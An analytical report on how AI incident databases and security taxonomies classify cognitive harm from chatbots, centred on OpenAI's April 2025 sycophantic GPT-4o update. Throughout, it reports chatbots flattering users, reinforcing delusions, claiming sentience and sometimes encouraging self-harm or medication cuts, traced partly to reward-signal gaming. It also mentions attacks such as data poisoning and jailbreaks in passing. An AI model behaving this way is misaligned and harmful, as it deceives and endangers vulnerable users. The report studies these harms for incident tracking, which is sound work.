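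The closest existing record is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106*, which groups the cases of several people whose delusions chatbots allegedly reinforced. One person reportedly misused ketamine on ChatGPT's advice, and police reportedly killed another in April after he asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity. The reports cover March to June 2025 and several products, including Microsoft's Copilot, but the incident has only one date, 13 June. A researcher who sorted records by date to look for effects of the April update would therefore find all these cases under 13 June, regardless of when they happened.

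### Incident 1253 and the problem of totals

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* draws on OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress or dependence each week. It is titled "Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions" and dated 27 October, the day OpenAI released the figures. It lists six overlapping groups as the harmed parties, including "Chatbot users" and "Emotionally vulnerable individuals", and names no specific person.

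Under the 2026 guide, this looks more like an issue. An estimate of how many people show signs of distress in a typical week doesn't describe a bounded episode. It also can't pass the but-for test, because some of those people would have been ill or suicidal even without ChatGPT. The title uses the suitably cautious word "associated", but Atherton and McGregor require a causal role.

The best defence of the record is that it contains more than the estimates. The editors also cite WIRED's reporting that some users had died, divorced or been hospitalised after long conversations with ChatGPT, and that families blamed the chatbot. Each of these events could support an incident if a source gave enough detail. But combining them with the estimates makes the record harder to interpret, because a reader could easily take the hundreds of thousands of people in OpenAI's figures as victims, when WIRED's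 reporting concerns a much smaller number.

The record is also dated October 2025, almost a year before the current guide, and Atherton and McGregor advise against changing old records piecemeal. If the editors revisit this one, they could keep OpenAI's estimates as an issue and create separate incident records for any people they can identify.

### A small average shift in belief

In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a flattering assistant made people more confident that they were right in a real quarrel. Random assignment makes this better evidence of causation than Raine's lawsuit or OpenAI's estimates. It would still count as an issue under the guide, because the finding is an average effect rather than a specific event.

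An average does not show which participants changed. If average ratings on a seven-point scale rise by half a point, half the participants may have moved by one point, or one in ten by five. An editor would also have no consequence to record, such as the end of a friendship.

The people affected are unlikely to report the harm themselves. Fortune (2026) reports that Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, said users don't realise sycophancy is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

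An automated monitor run by the OECD treated the same study differently. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Advice Due to Excessive Flattery, Study Finds* (2026), says the use of chatbots had "directly led to harm", but later calls the harm indirect in the same explanation. The monitor thus records a real finding that the AI Incident Database would not list as an incident. But it also treats possible damage to relationships and mental health as having already happened, which the experiments didn't establish.

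The AI Incident Database has not always strictly required a specific event. The title of Incident 734 also gives a rate, stating that leading AI models mimicked Russian disinformation in 33% of cases. An editor who wanted to include the flattery study could cite this incident as a precedent, though not a strong one under the new guide.

### Knowledge as something that can be harmed

The 2026 guide makes one kind of cognitive harm easier to label. Editors can now list "Epistemic integrity" among the harmed parties when an incident seriously impairs the ability of a bounded audience, institution or process to know things, check them or reason from reliable information. Atherton and McGregor suggest using this label for some cases of deceptive media and influence operations.

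Editors have already applied this tag more widely. One tagged record concerns Pravda, a network that allegedly flooded the internet with pro-Kremlin falsehoods, which AI models then repeated. Another concerns a woman in Seattle whom ChatGPT allegedly guided through reducing her seizure medication before her death. Only the first case involves an adversary, so the tag can cover damage to knowledge with or without one.

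The tag would not help with the April update, because editors add it only after deciding that something is an incident. The word "bounded" also matters, because a slight increase in self-righteousness among millions of unconnected users might be a serious loss, but those users don't form an audience in the usual sense.

### Why editors should keep the event rule

Outsiders can check claims about a specific event. In Raine's case, they have a date of death, a lawsuit and a response from OpenAI. If later reporting undermined an important claim, the editors could revise the record or remove it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its population estimates in the same way, because the company holds the conversations and decides what counts as a sign of psychosis.

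Tying each record to a specific event also helps editors avoid counting the same harm twice. Several news reports about Raine are grouped under one incident. However, some of the people in WIRED's reporting may already have their own records, and a reader of Incident 1253 cannot tell whether they do.

As a result, the database overrepresents harms that somebody noticed. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that it probably contains too many English-language reports, prominent companies and spectacular events, and that a lack of records doesn't show that no harm occurred. For chatbots, a death with a saved transcript and a bereaved family is much more likely to appear than a gradual loss of judgement.

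Dropping the event rule would not fix this, because some harms cannot be identified in individual cases. Suppose a drug raises the risk of a heart attack from 2% to 3%. Among 1,000 patients there will be about 30 heart attacks instead of 20, but no doctor can say which ten the drug caused. Researchers can find the increase by comparing groups, as Cheng and colleagues did with flattery, but not from a file of individual heart attacks alone, however complete.

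McGregor has proposed adding some of this missing context by tracking exposure as well as harm. As more self-driving cars take to the road, for example, crashes can rise even if the cars are getting safer per mile. The equivalent measure for an assistant might be injuries per million conversations. But someone would still have to identify the injuries, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

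### Why companies share attacks more readily than accidents

At the NIST workshop in May 2026, McGregor argued that product liability makes accident records harder to collect than security data, and he set out the legal reasoning more fully the following month. Anyone suing for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident record documents one. A detailed, honest explanation of the cause is the part of the record most useful to other engineers, and also the part the injured person's lawyers would most want. The risk is growing. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome.

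Existing arrangements are consistent with this argument. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities, with a narrow focus on national security and public safety. Slides published by NIST give jailbreaks and data poisoning as examples of the flaws. Sycophancy interferes with a model's intended function, but a report about it would be an odd fit for such a scheme.

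Within days of the April update, OpenAI publicly described a mistake in training and a general risk to users, without documenting harm to anyone in particular. Its openness seems to count against McGregor's argument, but the lack of a documented victim is consistent with caution about lawsuits. OpenAI may, however, simply not have known of an injured user at the time.

Reporting a security problem can also carry legal risk. AEI, an American think tank, notes that a company admitting to one could face a negligence claim from customers or shareholders, and that companies say they won't share such information without protection. Since 2015, a US framework has given them some protection when they report vulnerabilities to the government. Part of the difference in legal risk between reporting attacks and reporting accidents therefore comes from legislation. Lawmakers could offer similar protection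 for accident reports, but they would have to do so without preventing injured users from suing.

McGregor more modestly advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. Governments, in McGregor's view, should begin with AI security incidents, where there is more agreement, and broaden the collection later. This is politically realistic, but it would leave cases like the April update until last. McGregor also sees reasons to go further. Governments use a lot of AI, so they need to know how it fails. Careful companies could benefit too, because people will otherwise blame them for harm caused by the least responsible company in the industry, as McGregor told Bloomberg Government for *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*.

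## How incident taxonomies code cause, intent and harm

Someone has to classify each event in an incident database so that researchers can count similar ones together. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the OECD each have a scheme for this. All three allow for harm without an attacker, so an analyst can code the April 2025 ChatGPT update in any of them. But several codes fit the update, and the choice affects who appears responsible.

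### MIT: entity, intent and timing

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from earlier lists and sorts them by cause and by subject. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page defines three fields for the cause. "Entity" records whether the source presents AI, a human or something else as the main cause. "Intent" records whether the outcome of pursuing a goal was expected or unexpected. "Timing" records whether the risk arose before or after deployment.

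The subject fields consist of seven domains with 23 subdomains. The fifth domain, human-computer interaction, has two. Subdomain 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use", covers users who trust an AI system too much, treat it as a person or come to depend on it. Subdomain 5.2 covers loss of agency, such as when people hand important decisions to an AI system.

A language model has used these fields to code the incidents in the AI Incident Database, including Incident 1106, which groups several people whose delusions chatbots allegedly reinforced. The table compares the model's codes with those that would fit the April update.

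| Field | Incident 1106, coded by machine | April update |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | AI, because the model wrote the flattery, or human, because OpenAI chose the training signals |
| Intent | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Pre-deployment for the cause, post-deployment for any harm |
| Domain | Human-computer interaction | Human-computer interaction, misinformation or AI system safety |
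| Subdomain | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 5.1, 3.1 or 7.1 |

The choice between human and AI as the causal entity is close to arbitrary here. MIT's examples of a human cause include choosing poor training data, and OpenAI's staff did something like that. Its examples of an AI cause include generating harmful content, which the model then did.

Subdomain 5.1 is a reasonable label for Incident 1106, but it describes what users did. Someone who saw only the label would learn that people relied too much on chatbots, but not that the chatbots allegedly told some of them to stop taking their medication. Subdomain 3.1, on false or misleading information, would put more emphasis on the chatbots' replies. Subdomain 7.1 is closest to the cause of the April update, because it includes behaviour that conflicts with the developer's aims and that people introduced during development, for instance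 through reward hacking.

In practice, the timing code does little to distinguish incidents, since 958 of the 988 on the page are coded "Post-deployment" and only 22 "Pre-deployment". People usually notice harm after a release, even if the fault dates from training. The five largest domains on the page account for 948 incidents. If each incident has one domain, at most 40 remain for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm together.

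### CSET: design, failure or integration

CSET's scheme first classifies harm by kind. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) separate tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm, such as psychological harm, which usually can't be observed directly. In their example, a child sees a violent video on YouTube and cries. An onlooker can see the video and the tears but not the psychological harm, which could occur even if the child never cried.

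Intangible harm can lead to tangible harm, such as the cost of medical treatment. Hoffmann and Frase separate the two because people agree more readily on what counts as tangible, which makes the data more consistent. Separating them is a sensible way to get reliable counts, but it makes a hospital bill easier to record than the delusion that led to it.

They also distinguish a harm event, in which harm definitely occurred, from a harm issue, in which harm had a reasonable probability of occurring but did not. The April update has no identified victim, so an analyst would probably code it as an issue involving intangible harm.

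*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reviews more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database and identifies six mechanisms that cause harm. The intentional ones are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is deployed.

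Misuse and attacks don't fit the April update. Human oversight is a poor fit too, because Hoffmann's examples mostly involve people whose job is to check a machine, such as the staff who reviewed English-test recordings that voice recognition software had flagged for cheating. ChatGPT's users had no such job. That leaves three candidates, each of which would give work to a different group of people.

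| Mechanism | When it would fit | What Hoffmann suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | OpenAI wanted the harmful effect | Lawmakers prohibit uses that cause unacceptable harm |
| AI failure | The flattery was an error or malfunction | Developers test more thoroughly, and deployers offer complaints procedures with human review |
| Integration harm | The model did what it was built to do, with a damaging side effect | Deployers assess the likely impact and consult affected people before release |

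The argument for harm by design is that OpenAI tuned the assistant for approval and it behaved accordingly. Hoffmann includes some subtle commercial cases under this heading, such as online marketplaces that allegedly rigged search results to favour their own products. But those companies would have wanted the effect that hurt their rivals. No source reports that OpenAI wanted its users to hold false beliefs, and its own rules discouraged sycophancy.

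Those rules are also the best reason to call the update a failure, because the model behaved in a way that its developer had prohibited. Hoffmann adds that failures are generally unexpected, which fits less well with the testers' unease and the Slack channel on sycophancy.

Hoffmann defines integration harm by a mismatch between a system and its context. A scheduling algorithm used by Starbucks is a good precedent. The software matched shifts to the predicted number of customers, as the company wanted, but workers got unpredictable hours at short notice. Hoffmann thinks Starbucks probably did not mean to cause hardship. Similarly, a ChatGPT model trained partly on thumbs-up ratings gave users more of what they had rewarded, but caused harm that the ratings did not measure. The parallel is imperfect because ChatGPT was running in the setting it was made for.

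On balance, "AI failure" is the best code for the release of 24 and 25 April. "Integration harm" better suits OpenAI's decision on 28 April to return to the March version and accept some sycophancy, because behaviour that a company has chosen to accept is hardly unexpected. That code would direct attention to the people who approve releases as well as those who test models.

Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and that outsiders seldom know how a company made its decisions. The rule for borderline cases is therefore to assume that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This protects developers from accusations that nobody can prove, but the unintentional total then includes cases in which the coder didn't know the intent.

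Hoffmann tested the six mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures were the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. Slow cognitive harms are mostly missing from the sample. Hoffmann excluded the effects of AI overreliance on education and of AI companions on relationships because they rarely happen as separate incidents.

### The OECD's form and its automated monitor

The OECD defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, so a product can be involved in one without malfunctioning. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Based on OpenAI's evidence, the April update was a hazard, and it would become an incident if someone could link it to an injury.

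*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for an incident report, reduced from 88 candidates in four existing schemes. Seven are mandatory: the title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the system's name and the developer are optional. Someone could therefore submit a complete report on OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o while leaving those three fields blank.

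The harm type is easy to choose because "psychological" is on the list. Severity would be "hazard" or "serious hazard". In the optional fields, an analyst could link the event to the AI model and explain the link, select human autonomy as the relevant principle, and describe the rollback under actions taken.

The relation between the AI system and the harm is harder to code. The options include "direct cause", "contributing factor", "human error" and "overreliance and intentional misuse". That last option would cover both someone who trusted a flattering answer and someone who deliberately misused a chatbot. "Contributing factor" is the safer choice for the April update, and the form lets people select more than one option and add a comment.

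The form has no field for what the developer intended or stood to gain. The nearest is a box for using an AI system in an unintended or wrongful way, which doesn't apply to people who were using ChatGPT as offered. A reporter could explain the thumbs-up signal and the favorable A/B test results in the description, but a researcher couldn't filter thousands of reports for cases with a commercial motive.

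Most OECD records are generated automatically from news articles, not entered by people through a form. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024, which starts with a service that tracks more than 150,000 news articles a day. One language model removes news that seems irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Another model uses up to three articles about each event to fill in details such as the type of harm. The OECD does not check the accuracy of the articles, and it warns against treating the entries as its official view.

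### The Stanford chat logs

In 2026 the monitor recorded a research paper as an incident. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by a team led from Stanford University, covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from chatbots. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model OpenAI changed in April 2025, although the researchers could not identify which models nine of the participants had used.

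The team drew up 28 codes for individual messages, with separate codes for users and chatbots. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of these, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after 9.9%.

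This kind of coding can show influence in both directions, which MIT's entity field can't. After a user expressed romantic interest, for example, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest. The researchers note that such messages might prolong conversations or might result from a user already being absorbed.

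The percentages don't apply to chatbot users generally. The participants volunteered because they or their families believed a chatbot had done harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The study shows in detail how some very bad cases unfolded, but not how common they are or whether these people would have become ill anyway.

The OECD entry *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* lists the harm types as "Physical (death)" and "Psychological". Its AI-generated explanation is that use of the chatbots "directly led to" psychological harm. Editors following the AI Incident Database's rule on studies of patterns would class the study's percentages as an "issue" rather than an incident.

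The OECD's result is easier to defend for this study than for Cheng and colleagues' experiment on flattery. The chat logs come from particular people, one of whom died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, and journalists had confirmed some of the events. The OECD's definition also allows for a series of events and for indirect harm. But "directly" is a stronger claim than the study makes, and a single record for 19 people obscures what happened to each of them. Some participants had already appeared in the press, so their cases may be in the monitor twice.

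The AI Incident Database's rule would produce better data if editors could separate the individual cases from the percentages, but they often couldn't without names or dates. The stricter rule could then leave a well-documented death without an incident record unless a journalist had also written about it.

### How often coders agree

Codes are only useful for comparison if different people would choose the same ones. The Stanford team measured this with kappa, a statistic that corrects for lucky guesses:

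$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to code the messages and compared its choices with their own on a sample of 560. The model matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. Its kappa was 0.566, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 49% of the sample. The human coders had a kappa of 0.613 with one another, so the model did almost as well as they did, though agreement was not especially high in either case.

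The errors were more serious for some codes. The model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and two researchers who read them all confirmed 82. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it flagged for suicidal thoughts. The researchers used only the confirmed messages in their analysis, but a fully automated system would also have counted the 63 they did not confirm.

Less information is available about the machine coding of incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool behind the MIT codes. At the time, the tool used Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, once to summarise and classify each incident and again to rate the severity of the harm. Spot checks suggested that its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents, with more disagreement on qualitative kinds of harm. None of the ten kinds of harm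 on the severity scale is psychological, so the tool would have no obvious place to record the severity of a delusion that involved no physical injury or financial loss.

MIT now reports that the tool agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and says an article will give the details. The significance of this result depends on how well the experts agree. In the Stanford study, and in Morrin and colleagues' work on delusions, agreement between people was moderate or only a little better. Even high agreement would not rule out shared omissions, because two coders can both choose "overreliance" for Incident 1106 and overlook how the developer trained the model.

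For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), two researchers coded the incidents by hand. They trained on a random tenth, then coded the rest independently and resolved every disagreement through discussion. This probably removed careless mistakes, but it doesn't show whether another pair of researchers would have chosen the same codes.

### One case each of overreliance, addiction and lost autonomy

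Li and colleagues coded 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth's slides from the 2025 USENIX privacy engineering conference PEPR, gives the number of cases for each harm. Some of those counts are below.

| Harm | Cases |
|---|---|
| Impersonation or identity theft | 108 |
| Spreading misconceptions or false beliefs | 68 |
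| Sexualization | 46 |
| Loss of creativity or critical thinking | 19 |
| Emotional distress | 5 |
| Coercion or manipulation | 4 |
| Overreliance | 1 |
| Addiction | 1 |
| Loss of autonomy or agency | 1 |

The broader categories can mislead readers about how much cognitive harm was recorded. "Autonomy" is the largest, with 178 cases, but 108 are impersonation or identity theft and 69 are the loss of rights over someone's work or likeness, which leaves only the single case in the table.

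The numbers may be low because these harms are rare. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude found low rates, which gives this explanation some support. However, a count of one in 499 incidents doesn't account for how many people use chatbots or how often.

The other explanation, which has stronger evidence, is that the databases miss them. Both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC also specifies that it should be sudden. Li and colleagues say that harms that build up over time, such as weakened critical thinking, addiction and isolation among users, are therefore unlikely to appear. They also chose not to guess whether an incident was an early sign of a slower harm.

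The coding rules may also have hidden some cases. Li and colleagues recorded at most the two most severe kinds of harm for each incident. If someone became dependent on a chatbot and then died, they would record the death but might leave out the dependence.

Victims of impersonation also have good reason to complain, whereas users who enjoy flattery do not. This could partly explain why Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who weren't using the AI system.

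Li and colleagues published their paper in May 2025, before most of the press reports of chatbot delusions behind Incident 1106. A newer count would very likely find more such cases, but it would partly measure journalists' interest. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups data from the OECD's monitor into 14 themes and finds that coverage rises for some and fades or comes and goes for others.

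Under-recording is therefore the better explanation for such low numbers, but that does not mean the true numbers are high. Researchers would have to survey chatbot users or get data from the companies to find out.

### What "unintentional" leaves out

All the CSET codes that could plausibly apply to the April update are for unintentional harm, except harm by design, which the evidence doesn't support. "Unintentional" is accurate for the release, but it also covers events with very different causes.

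Some are plain mistakes. Hoffmann describes an algorithm that Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. It handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly, and produced wrong results for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Nobody wanted this, and the state could correct the error once a lawsuit exposed it.

Other harms are side effects that someone foresaw and accepted. OpenAI's return to the March version is an example, although the company was acting quickly to remove a worse one. MIT and CSET would probably code the remaining sycophancy differently. MIT defines an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so a strict reader could call it intentional. Under Hoffmann's rule for CSET, it would be unintentional because OpenAI did not want to hurt anyone.

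A commercial incentive can produce the same harm repeatedly without anyone making a technical mistake. OpenAI's A/B tests favoured the flattering model, and the company later set a target for more daily users. This suggests that the company would still have a reason to build another flattering model after correcting one reward signal, though it doesn't show that managers knowingly traded users' mental health for growth.

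The difference affects what other companies can learn from a record. If the cause was a coding error, they should look for the same bug. If managers had accepted the harm as a side effect, other companies should review who can approve a release and on what evidence. If the cause was a commercial incentive, they should reconsider how they measure a product's success, and regulators may need to act if competitors would gain by not changing.

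## Security schemes that already have a place for accidents

Organisations lose data to careless staff and burst pipes as well as to hackers, so some security schemes include categories for accidents. Two of them, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* and the incident-recording scheme VERIS, have had such categories for more than a decade. They are the best evidence that a security framework can cover harm that no attacker caused.

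### Accidents in NIST's risk guide

NIST wrote the guide mainly for US federal agencies. It defines threats broadly, so it includes four types of threat source: adversarial, accidental (people's mistakes in everyday work), structural (equipment or software failures) and environmental (disasters and outside failures such as power cuts).

For an adversary, the assessor fills in columns for capability, intent and targeting. The form for the other three types, including accidents, replaces these with a single column for the range of effects, so the assessor doesn't have to invent a goal. The assessor estimates likelihood from evidence such as how often similar things have happened.

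The April 2025 ChatGPT update fits the accidental type best. OpenAI's staff were doing their ordinary jobs, and NIST includes errors of omission in this type, which covers leaving a sycophancy test out of the release process. The structural type fits less well because it covers software that fails when conditions exceed what its makers expected, and GPT-4o was running normally.

The guide's categories can also cover some of the background to an accident. NIST notes that vulnerabilities can lie in an organisation's governance and business processes as well as in its computers, and gives "processes that are not risk-aware" as an example. A release process in which good test numbers outweighed testers' doubts could count as one. Another category, predisposing conditions, covers circumstances that make damage more or less likely once something has gone wrong, such as a building's location in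 a flood-prone area. One listed condition is the size of the population with access to a system, which would cover ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

An assessor could also calculate a risk level. NIST rates an accident as moderately likely if it happens between one and ten times a year. By Sam Altman's account, at least two updates in spring 2025 made ChatGPT too flattering, so that rating seems reasonable for such updates. If OpenAI also thought such an update was highly likely to hurt someone, and that the injury would be significant but not life-threatening, NIST's tables would give a moderate overall likelihood and a moderate risk.

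NIST's definition of a threat excludes cognitive harm from an AI product that is working. NIST's examples of harm to individuals include injury, loss of life and psychological mistreatment, but the definition covers such harm only when it comes through damage to information or the loss of a system. An assessor could record a patient's distress if a hospital's records leaked and neighbours hounded the patient over a diagnosis, but not if a working chatbot confirmed the same patient's delusion, even if the delusion did more damage.

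The scale for the range of effects has a similar limitation, because it rates an accident from very low to very high by how many of the organisation's "cyber resources" it affects. A flood that ruined most of OpenAI's servers would score high. The April update left the servers running, so an assessor could reasonably score it very low. Another assessor might count the default model as a critical resource and score the update higher, but either score would measure the effects on OpenAI's technology, not on its users.

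### How VERIS records a mistake

NIST's guide is for assessing risks, usually before anything happens, while VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, is for describing security incidents afterwards. Verizon, an American telecoms company, uses VERIS in its reports on data breaches. An analyst records who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how. The person may have acted by mistake. One of Verizon's examples is an employee who leaves sensitive documents in the seat pocket of a plane.

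VERIS's *Threat Actions* describes seven kinds of action: malware, hacking, social tactics, misuse, physical attacks, error and environmental events. Error has its own list of varieties and causes, and analysts use it regularly. In Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors*, a chapter of one breach report, more than half of the errors were misdelivery (sending information to the wrong person). Ordinary users made 87% of the errors.

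VERIS's *Topic Specific Guidance* gives the example of an employee who lost an unencrypted laptop holding 16 personal records. It records the motive as "NA", which VERIS's *Actor Variables* uses for unintentional actions. ATLAS case studies have no such option. The table compares the laptop loss with the April update.

| Question | Lost laptop | April update |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | An employee | OpenAI's staff |
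| With what motive? | NA | NA for the flattery, although the release was deliberate |
| What did they do? | Error: lost it through carelessness | Partly an error |
| Which asset did they affect? | The laptop | ChatGPT or its users |
| How did they affect it? | Lost the use of it and possibly exposed the data | No clear match |

VERIS does not count an action or omission as an error if someone chose it, or let it happen by default, and it only later turned out to be a bad idea. OpenAI chose to launch the update after weighing the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers, so the launch wouldn't count. The missing sycophancy test probably wouldn't either, because OpenAI seems to have left it out by default.

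An analyst could record the training as an error, because VERIS counts programming errors and malfunctions as errors and OpenAI's staff did not mean their changes to weaken the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The analyst could not record the decision to launch as an error, although managers at other companies could learn more from that decision than from the training. Misuse is the only other plausible category, but it covers people who use an organisation's resources in ways it did not intend, and OpenAI's staff were doing what the company wanted.

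The exclusion makes sense for data breaches, since many follow a spending or staffing decision that later looks unwise. But the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024), which adapts VERIS for an Australian state, shortens the definition of error and omits the exclusion. An analyst using that version might code the whole update as an error.

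The harm is harder to represent than the cause. Under the Queensland Government scheme, an event is a confirmed incident only if it compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information asset. "Person" is one of the asset types, so an analyst could record ChatGPT's users as the asset, but would then have to choose which of the three properties they had lost. Integrity is the closest, but it means that an asset is unchanged from its "original or authorised state", and people routinely change their minds without authorisation. The scheme includes people mainly because attackers can exploit them, and the guideline describes them as often the weakest element in cybersecurity.

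People who have tried to connect VERIS with ATT&CK disagree about how to handle errors. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS methodology* leaves the Error and Environmental categories out of its mapping because neither describes intentionally malicious behaviour. The VERIS Common Attack Framework, created by the maintainers of VERIS, instead extends ATT&CK with techniques for all the actions in VERIS. That should include errors, which would make it a precedent for adding accidents to ATT&CK's structure. But because the added techniques describe VERIS actions, they would be more useful for recording incidents such as a lost laptop than harm from a flattering chatbot.

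### AI security lists that include harm to users

Some newer lists written specifically for AI include more about users. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, had an entry called Overreliance in its original top ten for applications built on language models. It covered people who trust a model's output without checking it, which can happen without an attacker. Overreliance was a full entry, as prompt injection was.

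The 2025 edition instead has an entry called Misinformation, which *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) matches to chatbots that invent facts and present them with authority. This is also a full entry, and a false statement doesn't need an attacker. But the new title emphasizes the model's errors, and flattery can do harm without any false statement.

Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy of failures in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, separates safety from security at the top level, so harm without an attacker is a full category there too. It is less directly relevant to the April update because the flattery happened in ordinary conversation and did not depend on ChatGPT carrying out tasks.

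The networking company Cisco has tried to combine safety and security in one list. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, define AI safety broadly, as helping to ensure that AI systems behave ethically, reliably and in line with human values. They point out that harmful output can occur without an attack, and list 25 kinds of harmful content, including hate speech, self-harm, misinformation and unauthorised medical advice.

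The 25 kinds of harmful content make up more than a fifth of the framework's 112 subtechniques, but their position in the list is odd. Chang and colleagues define the 19 top-level objectives as attackers' goals, and they put all 25 kinds under the fifteenth. Cisco's public guide, *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, also describes the list as organised by attacker objective and technique. If a chatbot gives a willing user bad medical advice, the advice is therefore listed under an attacker's goal even though nobody had that goal. External Harms in ATLAS has much the same problem, although Cisco at least acknowledges that there may be no attacker.

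None of the 25 categories is sycophancy, dependence or delusion, though a few of the April model's replies would still fit one. The affirmations celebrating hunger could count as self-harm content, but praise for the soggy cereal cafe would fit only if someone treated it as unauthorised financial advice. Chang and colleagues intend the categories partly for guardrails and content moderation, which often check replies individually. Sycophancy is harder to catch this way because it is a tendency across many replies, most of which look harmless.

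Another part of Cisco's list comes close to describing what caused the flattery in the April update. Under the objective Feedback Loop Manipulation, Chang and colleagues include the subtechniques Reinforcement Biasing and Reinforcement Signal Corruption. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal probably did bias its model's training towards flattery. But both subtechniques belong to Training Data Poisoning, which is an attack, and no one poisoned OpenAI's data.

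### Adding trust and autonomy to what security protects

Aydin, an independent researcher, proposes that security should protect trust and autonomy as well as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Trust means justified confidence in an AI system's claims "when facing adversarial manipulation". Autonomy means that people keep their independent judgement when they use AI, and its definition doesn't mention an adversary.

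Autonomy is the property missing from VERIS. If analysts could choose it, they could record that the April update put users' judgement at risk without treating a person's beliefs as data. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies changed how people judged their own quarrels, which is some evidence that flattery can cause this kind of harm. Analysts would still need to decide how much influence is too much, because a good friend's advice also changes people's judgement.

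The rest of the proposal, however, is about attackers who manipulate an AI system's reasoning. Aydin says AI safety research covers non-adversarial or mixed settings, and presents "cognitive cybersecurity" as a complement that deals with adversaries. The proposal's seven vulnerabilities are all weaknesses of AI systems, such as inventing citations or accepting false information planted in a conversation, and none of them measures a loss of human autonomy.

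Aydin's measure of whether a defence works also assumes an attack. In 12,180 trials on seven kinds of AI model, Aydin compared normal use, an attack, and an attack with a defence in place. The effectiveness of a defence is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{attack+mitigation}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{attack}}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a defence cuts the success rate from 80% to 20%, $\eta$ is 0.75. A negative value means that the defence made things worse. This happened with some prompts that told models to verify information, which made some of them more likely to accept planted errors.

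No attack occurred in April, so the formula has no success rate to use. A developer could easily substitute the rate at which a model endorses users' false beliefs, then compare that rate with and without a defence.

The risk score is a more serious problem. Aydin multiplies how often an attack succeeds by its impact and by a factor for differences between models, then rescales the result from 0 to 10. But Aydin sets the impact to 1 for all seven vulnerabilities. An invented citation and a recommendation distorted by emotional language therefore count as equally damaging, and the score doesn't reflect what happened to the user.

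Aydin bases the case for autonomy partly on a study of 151 people, in which a three-minute lesson on checking AI output improved security-related decisions by 7.87 percentage points. This suggests that brief training can make people more careful, but it doesn't show that AI had reduced their autonomy, or that the lesson would help someone who enjoys an assistant's praise and sees no reason to check its output. Aydin also recommends pauses and confirmation steps before people act on AI advice, which could be useful with or without an attacker. However, autonomy is not yet a full category, because the proposal has no way of measuring when someone has lost it.

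### NIST's proposed category for malfunctions

In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, including those beyond cybersecurity. In the opening presentation, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model or poisoning its data. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm in some other way.

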